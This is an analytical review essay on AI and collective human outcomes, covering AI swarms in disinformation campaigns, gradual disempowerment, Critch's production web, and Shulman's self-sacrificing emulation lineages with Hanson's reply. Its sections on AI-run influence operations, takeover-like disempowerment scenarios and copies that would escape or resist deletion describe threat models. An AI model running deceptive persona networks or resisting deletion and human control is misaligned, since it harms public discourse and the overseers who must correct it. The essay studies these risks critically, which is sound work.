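Similar answers matter more if people adopt them. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, whose title gives the result: generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". Both effects can occur together. Suppose 100 people are writing short stories for an anthology, and a model offers each of them a plot about a lighthouse keeper that is better than their own idea. Each writer who accepts improves their story, but the anthology becomes less varied as more of them accept.

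But the effect may depend on how people and models take turns. Hemmatian and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which people and AI created things together over many rounds. The AI-only groups started out more diverse than the mixed groups but lost that diversity, and the mixed groups eventually became the more diverse. People seem to have kept adding new things while the AI preserved what was already there. Hemmatian and colleagues do not say how large either effect was. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that people can absorb a model's wording, though its players, unlike novelists, earned money for matching their partners.

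### AI personas in public debate

Nobody in the mixed groups described so far was trying to deceive anyone. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned about people who would use the same advantages to deceive others. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

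A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by *The Jerusalem Post* in September 2026, traced thousands of AI-run fake accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. American officials said that agents had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and its agents posted both for and against Israel's prime minister. IntelEye said that it was doing defensive research, not running influence campaigns, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful. The following month, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had hidden behind fake journalists and a think tank. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found growing amounts of AI-written content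 and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 American election, though it relied on software that guesses whether a message is AI-written.

An operation can run thousands of accounts without being a swarm in the full sense. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote in October that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from people using AI to write propaganda and from centrally managed networks of invented personas. The accounts in the newspaper investigation may fall between such a network and a swarm, since the reports give little detail on whether the agents learned from reactions or divided up the work. The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgement and local knowledge while AI supplies translation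 and volume.

The larger harms are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, or run millions of small experiments to find the most effective message. They say whether this happens depends partly on how platforms reward engagement. The false majority seems the most plausible, because people often judge an opinion by how many others appear to hold it. If they believe a thousand people independently hold an opinion, they will give it far more weight than a single operator's message deserves.

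However, a campaign can reach people without changing their minds. In Russia's human-run 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such a campaign cheaper and better targeted. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains in question whether they change public opinion.

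### Ordinary influence or a loss of individuality

People have always picked up words, tastes and opinions from one another, and the group without any agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment converged too. Someone who calls a figure a rabbit because everyone else does gives up little individuality, just as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Convergence can also mean that people have learned something. Hemmatian and colleagues cite simulations in which networks of AI agents that exchanged opinions tended to settle on the accurate answer. If a model persuades a million people that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, their views become more alike without the loss of anything valuable.

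A conversation between two people normally changes both of them. In the tangram game, however, people did most of the adjusting once agents made up at least a third of the group. With 18 agents, people adopted wording they agreed with less, which Chen and colleagues attribute more to conformity than to persuasion. Ordinary conformity still leaves groups different from one another. Two villages that rarely meet will develop different jokes and names for things, even if everyone within each village talks alike. If both villages consult the same model every day, those differences may disappear too, without anyone feeling pressure to conform.

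The tangram game seems better described as ordinary influence, since players earned money for agreeing and probably didn't care much about the figure. Chen and colleagues could learn more by asking the same players to describe it again a month later, alone and with no reward for agreeing. If players still listed triangles instead of going back to calling it a rabbit, the agents had changed how they saw the figure, and the players had not just been coordinating. A lasting change in political or moral opinions would be much more serious, especially if people believed they had reached those opinions independently. Even then, each person could still change their mind alone, which might not be possible for people whose minds were directly joined.

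## How companies, states and markets can stop serving people

Long before computers, people built systems that took in more information than anyone could read and produced decisions that nobody had made alone. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, counts markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences for this reason. Like a machine-learning program, each reduces the world to a few standard inputs and works from their patterns. A market uses prices, and a bureaucracy uses the boxes ticked on forms. Neither requires an understanding of what lies behind those inputs. When the price of wheat rises, bakers buy less of it, even if most of them never learn whether a drought or a war caused the rise.

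Other writers have made the same comparison. The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called companies "very old, very slow AIs" in a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) also counts democracies as "slow-AI" systems. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* instead treats large AI models as a new social technology that reorganises information people have already produced, much as markets and bureaucracies do.

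In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) takes Hobbes's picture of the state as an artificial man almost literally. He argues that modern states and companies resemble machines because the same design works with different people in different places. For example, Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous, though they have little else in common. Wealth and life expectancy grew enormously after these designs spread, and Runciman calls this growth "the First Singularity", after the futurists' word for a moment when machines transform human life.

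Runciman doesn't want to get rid of states and companies. In a 2023 interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, he said that they are efficient because they are impersonal, and that personal rule is corrupt and dangerous. But he also pointed out that they control all four of the things people most often fear will end the world: AI, climate change, engineered or escaped diseases, and nuclear weapons. A president who orders a nuclear strike kills nobody unless a whole apparatus carries out the order.

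### Why a company is not a superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that superintelligent machines would be something new, even if companies are already AIs that people have lived with for centuries. A company is far better than an individual only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing's staff can design a much better airliner than any one engineer could. But if Microsoft had entered a Go contest in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The article suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, which would explain why companies often make plans that their cleverest employee could have improved.

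Companies also think no faster than their staff do, and they can't redesign their employees' brains. Few even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Companies also face rivals, governments and customers who are about as quick and clever as they are. Employees limit what companies can do, since even a tobacco company's staff would presumably refuse to turn the whole world, including themselves, into paperclips, as the machine in a well-known thought experiment does.

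This seems right about companies as they are now. But nearly every limit that Arbital lists comes from companies being made of people. AI staff could think faster than people, and their developer could copy and improve them. Whether they would refuse to do something terrible depends on how well their training worked. Even when agents did object in Shen and colleagues' consultancy experiments, they often stopped receiving emails from their co-workers. So the reply is much less reassuring about a company that has replaced most of its people. Danzig expected the most immediate problems with AI to come from how bureaucracies and markets would use it.

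### How institutions drift from their purposes

Institutions can lose sight of their purposes without AI. Suppose a government wants its employment offices to help people into lasting jobs, and pays each office for every client who starts work. Officials will be tempted to concentrate on clients who would have found a job anyway, and to send the others to jobs that last a week. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The government can't easily give up measuring, because ministers have no time to meet every client.

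The people who run an institution also have interests of their own. A manager may prefer a quiet life to the higher profits that the owners want. These interests can harm owners, but they can also protect outsiders. Arbital gives the example of a company that would gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive. Much of the benefit would go to shareholders, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison, so they have a good reason to refuse. An AI system has no such personal reason and would have to refuse on other grounds.

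Competition limits how far anybody can resist these pressures. Stross compares revenue to breathing, because a company needs it to pursue any other goal and will go bust or be taken over by a competitor without it. If one of ten paint makers pays to clean its waste water, and customers notice only the price of the paint, the other nine can undercut it. The same may be true of states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

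Drift can also be reversed. Stross describes the car, oil and road-building industries as a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. But cars in the 1930s were not required to have brakes on all four wheels, and those of the 1950s came without seat belts as standard. Governments then made manufacturers build safer cars. Stross worries that regulators often come from the industry they regulate, or act too late. For example, the European Union's rule about warning people of tracking cookies took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors.

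### What keeps institutions in line

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the main thing that has kept such drift within bounds. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
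2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
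6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how an economy serves people. Farmers, scientists, lorry drivers and baristas make sure that people in rich countries can buy one, though most of them work for their own benefit and none has to care about the customer. The customer gets coffee because she can pay for it, and she can probably pay because somebody else needs her work.

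Kulveit and colleagues find a similar mixture of deliberate control and control through need in states and cultures:

| | Control that people exert on purpose | Control that comes from being needed |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, boycotts, strikes, choice of employer | Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers |
| State | Votes, public consultations, protests | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials |
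| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need living people to hold them and pass them on |

The columns depend on each other. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money, which most of them earn by working. Even an election changes little unless officials and soldiers obey the winner.

The influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they can refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers while still autocracies, and think investing in education helped turn both into democracies within about two generations.

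Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people, are the nearest thing to a test of the argument. These governments tend to depend less on their citizens and to buy the loyalty of powerful groups, which supports the argument. But oil doesn't always have that effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. The effect of no longer needing people's taxes may depend on the institutions a country has by then.

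### What happens as labour's share falls

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. The first figure reflects what the output is for, and the second reflects who gets paid for making it. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people.

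The table shows how wages might change as AI takes over more of the work. The first row sets today's output at 100, and the other rows are invented.

| Total output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

In the third row, workers earn two-thirds more than they do today. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, since people get richer but have less influence over what the economy does. If the price of land rose as fast as output, workers' wages would buy only a sixth as much land as they do today. In the last row, total wages have fallen by two-thirds. If people have no other income, this could become absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic necessities while the economy grows rapidly. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers might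 stop making goods that only people need.

Wages could rise for years before collapsing, as they do in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by Korinek and Suh. While a few tasks still need people, those who can do them are valuable. Once machines can do them too, nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. Rising wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

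Consumers could still have a lot of money. If consumer spending stayed at 70% of output in the third row, it would be 700, while wages would be 100. Dividends, rents and government payments would have to cover at least the other 600. Many pensioners already live on such income without any obvious loss of dignity. But this income depends on property law and government policy, and a government can stop a payment more easily than an employer can do without all its workers.

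Firms have several reasons to replace people with AI, even if nobody wants that outcome. They can copy a trained AI system cheaply, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. People may also stop preparing for jobs before AI can do them. A student who expects software to replace translators in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning Hungarian. The resulting shortage of translators then gives firms another reason to buy the software.

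### How trouble in one system spreads to the others

AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. Websites already test different versions of their pages to see which keeps people looking longest, and AI could do the same with stories, slogans and whole ideologies. In the past, an ideology that killed off its followers tended to die with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an ideology could escape this limit if AI systems kept it alive and spread it.

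Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of culture that persists in AI models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Newspapers and social media reported the conversations, and the reports became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce much the same character in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, so the case only faintly resembles what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

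Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and public opinion can influence one another for any purpose, so people can't rely on governments to restrain companies or on public opinion to restrain governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Even a successful remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen a generous income, it would solve the problem of lost wages. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

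Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. There is good historical evidence that governments and companies treat people better when they need them. The prediction that this need will mostly disappear assumes that AI and robots will eventually do nearly everything people are paid to do. Human extinction would also require governments to keep ignoring their people even as they starve. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction plausible but do not estimate how likely it is.

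### Signs of disempowerment

Labour's share of output is worth tracking but isn't sufficient, because it would also fall if everyone retired early on the profits of AI companies they jointly owned and controlled. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of output, how many major business decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular writing and music people still produce. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

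None of these directly measures influence. A company's directors might approve every decision but always follow the software's advice, or they might delegate thousands of decisions and overrule any they dislike. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at cases where the directors disagreed with the software's advice.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the process. In the model, AI systems draw attention to dramatic crises, so institutions devote their money and experts to emergencies and neglect long-term planning. As their staff become less capable, institutions leave more decisions to AI, which weakens the staff further. Human capacity in the simulation falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Two safeguards, a way for people to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems,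 delay this to 25 to 35 years.

These figures depend on the equations and rates that Sahoo chose, and are not measurements. They do illustrate how a safeguard might fail, since a right to contest decisions is of little use once nobody remembers how to make them. But a model in which officials responded to early failures by hiring and training more people could easily produce a different result.

### The production web

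The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy without people in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He compared it to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use them to conquer territory with more resources. He admitted that the idea was weird and that he had probably gone too far. Five years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in more detail how such an economy might arise, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

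In Critch's story, technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces most of them. Firms that refuse it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, because they make deals faster than firms with human staff. Eventually they need nothing from outside their own network, which Critch calls the production web.

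For a while, people do well. Goods are cheap, and the workers the firms replace retire on generous terms. American-style competition law, which is based on harm to consumers, gives courts no reason to step in. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out because the machines, unlike people, don't need them.

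No company or AI system in the story sets out to kill anyone. Critch also tells versions with different details but the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that turns out the same way whoever carries out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave. Critch thinks competitive pressure keeps the production web on course in a similar way, so making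 one company behave well, or shutting it down, would not be enough.

Critch advises against thinking of the process as an agent. It might still count as one under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition if an outsider could predict how the web would respond to each new obstacle by assuming that the web was maximising production. But the stories are not evidence that a real economy would behave like this, and their shared ending is unsurprising because Critch wrote every version. In 2024, he gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

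### Whether good advice would be enough

People with honest and capable AI advisers would probably notice if they were drifting into disaster. A minister could ask whether a policy was likely to leave citizens powerless in thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

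Honest advice might even speed up the replacement of workers. A paint maker who asks whether to replace her staff may be told, correctly, that her rivals are about to replace theirs and that she will go bankrupt if she doesn't do the same. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described a similar trap.

Advisers could also help rivals agree to slow down together, by suggesting fair terms and checking that everyone kept to them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend better tools for bargaining, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. A slow process leaves years for such negotiations, so in the slow versions of Critch's story people would have to fail to coordinate for much longer than in the fast ones. Good advice would make people much less likely to lose control without realising it, but it would not by itself make their agreements binding.

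### What owners and voters could still do

People keep their shares and their right to vote when companies automate. If every company in the production web faithfully serves its shareholders, the profits still belong to people, however fast the companies trade. Shareholders can spend those profits on food, parks or anything else, and they can tell the companies not to use up the oxygen. On this view, Critch's story only works if the companies are badly aligned to begin with, and then aligning them properly would solve the problem.

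Critch describes companies with opaque goals that came from training on what had been good for business. But companies that faithfully serve their shareholders could also cause harm. If a factory's pollution harms everyone a little, its owners get all the profit and bear only a small part of the harm. Every company could then obey its shareholders while the air got steadily worse. Governments have often passed laws to deal with this kind of problem, and shareholders would surely demand them if the air became bad enough to threaten their lives.

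Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that legal ownership is enough to preserve power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' decline was relative, since they did not starve and many of their descendants are still rich. People who own nothing would be in a much worse position. Their claim on the economy would depend on their votes, and politicians might increasingly rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws.

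The objection therefore seems stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of disempowerment. Owners have a reason to keep the planet habitable, but less reason to share control of the economy with others. A small group might also use AI to seize power deliberately, which is a different danger from a gradual loss of power that nobody planned.

### How societies push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that people would not accept their decline as quietly as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Jedlička objects that they describe feedback that worsens the decline but hardly any that would slow it. Their account gives little room to unions, political movements or open conflict. It also assumes that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, China and the European Union have very different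 laws and institutions.

People have often resisted new machines. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. Jedlička thinks future movements may be stronger, because AI threatens many highly skilled workers who know how to organise. He expects people who depend on the AI industry to form one bloc and those who have lost work or independence to form an opposing one.

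Jedlička also thinks that predictions about AI can change what happens. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may force governments to restrict AI long before it could take over, an upheaval he calls a "social singularity". A warning like *Gradual Disempowerment* could then help prevent the outcome it predicts.

The criticism is fair about what Kulveit and colleagues leave out, and it applies even more to Sahoo's simulation. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that protests could stop working if governments used AI to predict unrest and machines to suppress it, so they do not simply assume that people will be passive. National differences might not help for long either. If some countries held back from AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

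There is also clearer historical evidence that people resist than that they win. The Luddites delayed the power loom only briefly. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out. When people resist may matter more than how angry they are. The screenwriters' strike in 2023 could stop work because studios still needed their scripts, whereas a strike by people nobody needs would not stop anything.

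## Groups made of copies of a single mind

An employer who could copy one willing worker could always replace every striker by the next morning, so any strike would fail. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copying would eventually fill the economy with groups whose members let themselves die for the group. Nobody can yet make the emulations of human brains he was writing about, but AI developers already save, copy and delete their models in much the way he described.

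### From copying to self-sacrifice

A translator might work brilliantly for two hours each morning, slow down after lunch and do nothing while she sleeps. If she were an emulation, her employer could save her state when she was at her best, then start a new copy from that state for each short job and delete it when the job was done. For a longer job, a copy could first read the background documents, and the employer would then save a new state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

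A lineage, meaning all the copies that descend from one scanned person, can use the method fully only if its members accept deletion, because a copy that wanted to go on living would have a reason to escape. A copy would have no such reason if it saw its replacement as a continuation of itself, or if it cared more about a shared project than about its own survival.

Such a lineage could also improve itself by experiment. It could teach a thousand copies by a thousand methods, keep the one that learned most, delete the rest and start again from the winner. It could also test software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, though most would impair the copy. Shulman expected these gains to matter more than those from copying a mind on a good morning, because they accumulate. Some would work only on the brain they were found in, so competitors could not use them.

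The lineage could also test the loyalty of one saved state at length, with staged temptations and direct inspection of the software, and then reuse that state. Experience might change a copy's values, so each copy would agree to stop after a limited time. One thorough examination would then cover a billion workers. Shulman imagined them staffing armies and treaty inspectorates as well as offices. They could also keep agreements that would otherwise need courts to enforce them. For example, an improved worker is profitable only while copies of it are scarce, and a lineage that shares its profits can refrain from making too many.

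It is hard to know how many people would accept all this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the copy in that case is a successor, whereas here a twin goes on working after you stop, and people who say they would survive the machine might still refuse to step into it. Very few volunteers would be needed, though, because they could be copied. Some might also accept deletion without expecting to survive it, as soldiers sometimes accept death.

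The last step is competition. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. More copies push wages down and the price of computers up until a copy earns only what it costs to run. A lineage that gets slightly more work out of the same computer can then outbid the others for it, and emulations that insist on living can't afford to match the bid. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman thought economies of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country with a ban would soon be much weaker than one without. He concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

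### How quickly a small advantage spreads

A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a self-sacrificing lineage starts with a share *p*₀ of the population, and in each copying cycle it grows by a fraction *s* more than everybody else. After *n* cycles, its share *p*ₙ satisfies

*p*ₙ / (1 − *p*ₙ) = (1 + *s*)ⁿ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)

A lineage that starts at 1% of the population has one member for every 99 others, so it reaches half the population after *n* cycles, where (1 + *s*)ⁿ = 99. With an advantage of 5% per cycle, that takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 cycles.

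| Extra growth per cycle | Cycles from 1% to half | Cycles from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 9,195 |
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 5% | 94 | 188 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |

If a cycle takes a week, 94 cycles take less than two years. But the model assumes that the advantage never shrinks, every copy inherits it, and nobody imitates or stops the lineage. If the rest of the population caught up after 30 cycles, the lineage would stay at about 4%.

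Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe a faster route. If the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the second best and lets anybody copy him, every employer might choose him. His copies would then fill the whole profession, even though the difference is too small to notice in an office. In the table, an advantage of 0.1% builds up slowly over thousands of cycles, but here it takes effect faster because employers compare the candidates directly.

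The second-best worker could ask for slightly less money. That would work today, but not in Shulman's market, where wages have already fallen to the cost of the computer. Employers would also have to measure the small difference in skill between the best and second-best workers, which seems hopeless for translators, whose reviewers often disagree about much larger differences. And this kind of selection rewards skill and a willingness to be copied, which doesn't imply a willingness to die. A translator who loved the idea of a million copies of herself, but fought every deletion, might still win at first.

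### The war example

Shulman thought superorganisms would also be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but with retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Starting such a war would give ordinary people a nine in ten chance of death, but he argued that for a superorganism the losses would be no worse than a normal day's deletions, because the survivors could copy themselves onto new hardware.

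A population cut to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, which takes ten weeks if it doubles every three weeks. The attacker would also have to rebuild its computers and power stations, and a third country, which the example leaves out, could destroy it in the meantime. The example also assumes that the self-concerned emulations have no backups. An emulation with a recent copy of itself in a bunker might expect to lose a few days of memories instead of its life, and so might be nearly as reckless as a superorganism. Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on people's fear of dying, and it could weaken wherever a government can restore the dead from a file, whether or not those people share its aims.

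### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about copied minds since 1994, replied to this argument in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that emulations might copy themselves in vast numbers, but doubted that shared values would be easy to achieve or that the copies would need them.

Hanson argued from history that values are more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. Successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. He suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that a large mind could easily store in every part of itself. But values, he thought, may be mixed up with skills and habits. As each part of a large system adapts to its own circumstances, its values may change too, and the changes could be hard to find and correct. Even if emulations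 made loyalty easier to enforce, he expected loyal groups to become somewhat larger, not to include all of civilisation.

Resetting the copies prevents drift but erases what they have learned. Suppose one copy of the translator spends a year on patents and another spends a year on poetry. Each gets better at her own work, and there may be no way to combine what they learned in one mind. The lineage can keep both specialists, who will become less alike, or go back to the original, who is worse at both jobs. Hanson thought that relying on one central version could greatly reduce innovation. He also thought evolution had already made people good at belonging to loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

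His other objection was that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains without any devotion to a group. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long worked under the threat of starvation without belonging to a superorganism. Such deals would favour emulations that accept them peacefully, but this would require much less than loyal devotion. Each lineage would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying the same law among its own copies would take little extra effort.

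In a note he added later, Hanson accepted that all the workers who do some range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a bit better. But he saw no reason why it should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### What is left of the argument

This reply leaves Shulman's claims about productivity mostly intact. Hanson does not dispute that working from a good saved state would be useful, and his contracts would allow it. But an emulation that agreed yesterday to end today may have changed its mind, and somebody then has to enforce the agreement. A lineage whose members do not mind ending avoids that expense, though the saving may not be large if the police already exist.

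Testing a mind's values once and relying on that result for every copy seems sound for short jobs. A copy that spends five years learning a trade has time for its values to drift, unlike one that answers a single letter and stops. Superorganisms should therefore do best where the work consists of short tasks.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a loyal lineage to a loyal world. The best lawyer is unlikely to be the best plumber, so it is more likely that many lineages would each dominate their own trade and buy services from the rest. That would still be a very strange society. If every lawyer in a country remembered the same childhood, they might set fees and lobby the government almost as one person, and they would all have the same blind spots. These effects make the concession in Hanson's note more significant than it sounds.

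### AI models as copies

Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general, not only to emulations, in his abstract for an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Today's AI models fit the argument's opening steps better than people would. A developer trains a model once, and every new conversation starts from the same saved state. Developers end these conversations all the time without having to find a model that agrees to it.

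Some evidence even suggests that a fresh start helps. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave AI agents up to 20 hours to rebuild each of three difficult programs. Some agents continued one long conversation, while others periodically passed the code to a new session with no memory of the earlier work. The fresh sessions made faster early progress every time, and on one program, with the newer of two models, they also finished clearly ahead. The agents in long conversations tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar plateau. When a team of agents kept its old sessions, 30 further proposals from each agent improved the result by only 1.4%.

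Running several copies at once helped less. On randomly chosen programming tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that extra copies raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, an agent passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. But the lone agent reached 75% after the researchers added a short instruction to examine the original program first. A newer model passed 88% alone, and helpers added only two points.

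### Which of them is the individual

It isn't obvious what the members of such a group are. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of an AI system, if any, we should count as one mind. They think a strong candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Within a conversation, a model carries a great deal of information forward. When Llama 3 70B reaches the 101st token (a word or part of a word), it draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous hundred. No such streams connect separate conversations. A particular machine is probably not the mind, because successive replies in a conversation may come from computers in New York, Texas and California, each also serving other people. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views that identify the mind partly by its persona, the character that the model adopts.

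*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares AIs to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. Pando can be counted as one organism or as thousands, depending on the purpose of the count. For Shulman's argument, it matters whether the individual is the whole model or a single conversation. If it is the model, the end of a conversation is no sacrifice, and there is no group. If it is the conversation, huge numbers of individuals end every day, but they are not a superorganism, because they have not offered to die for a shared aim.

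Copies of a model may have different values. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A different prompt can bring out a different character. Testing a saved emulation would reveal more about its copies than testing a saved model does, because the emulation would be one person with one past.

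### Whether copies cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots always cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But a CliqueBot will betray a program that behaves identically if its code has one extra blank line. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots can cooperate without checking that they are copies, which supports Hanson's view that coordination does not need sameness.

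AI models usually cannot read one another's code, so they have to rely on what they are told. In Long and Teplica (2025), *The AI in the Mirror*, four copies of a model played a game in which each received ten points a round and could put some of them into a common pot, which grew before the players shared it. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were told to value the common good contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing against themselves. Copies told to be selfish showed no significant difference. In one set of two-player games, the researchers falsely told models that they faced themselves. Three of the four models then contributed less if their instructions favoured the common good and more if their instructions were selfish. Believing that it is playing a copy of itself can therefore make a model contribute more or less, at least in these older models.

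Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 models with one another and with themselves, making 276 pairs. Pairs that represented text more similarly cooperated better. In a game of guessing a partner's secret word, the most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar. But more similar pairs wrote stories and poems that were less original, an effect that was clearer on some tasks than on others. This fits Hanson's worry about innovation, although the models were fairly small and the study shows only a correlation.

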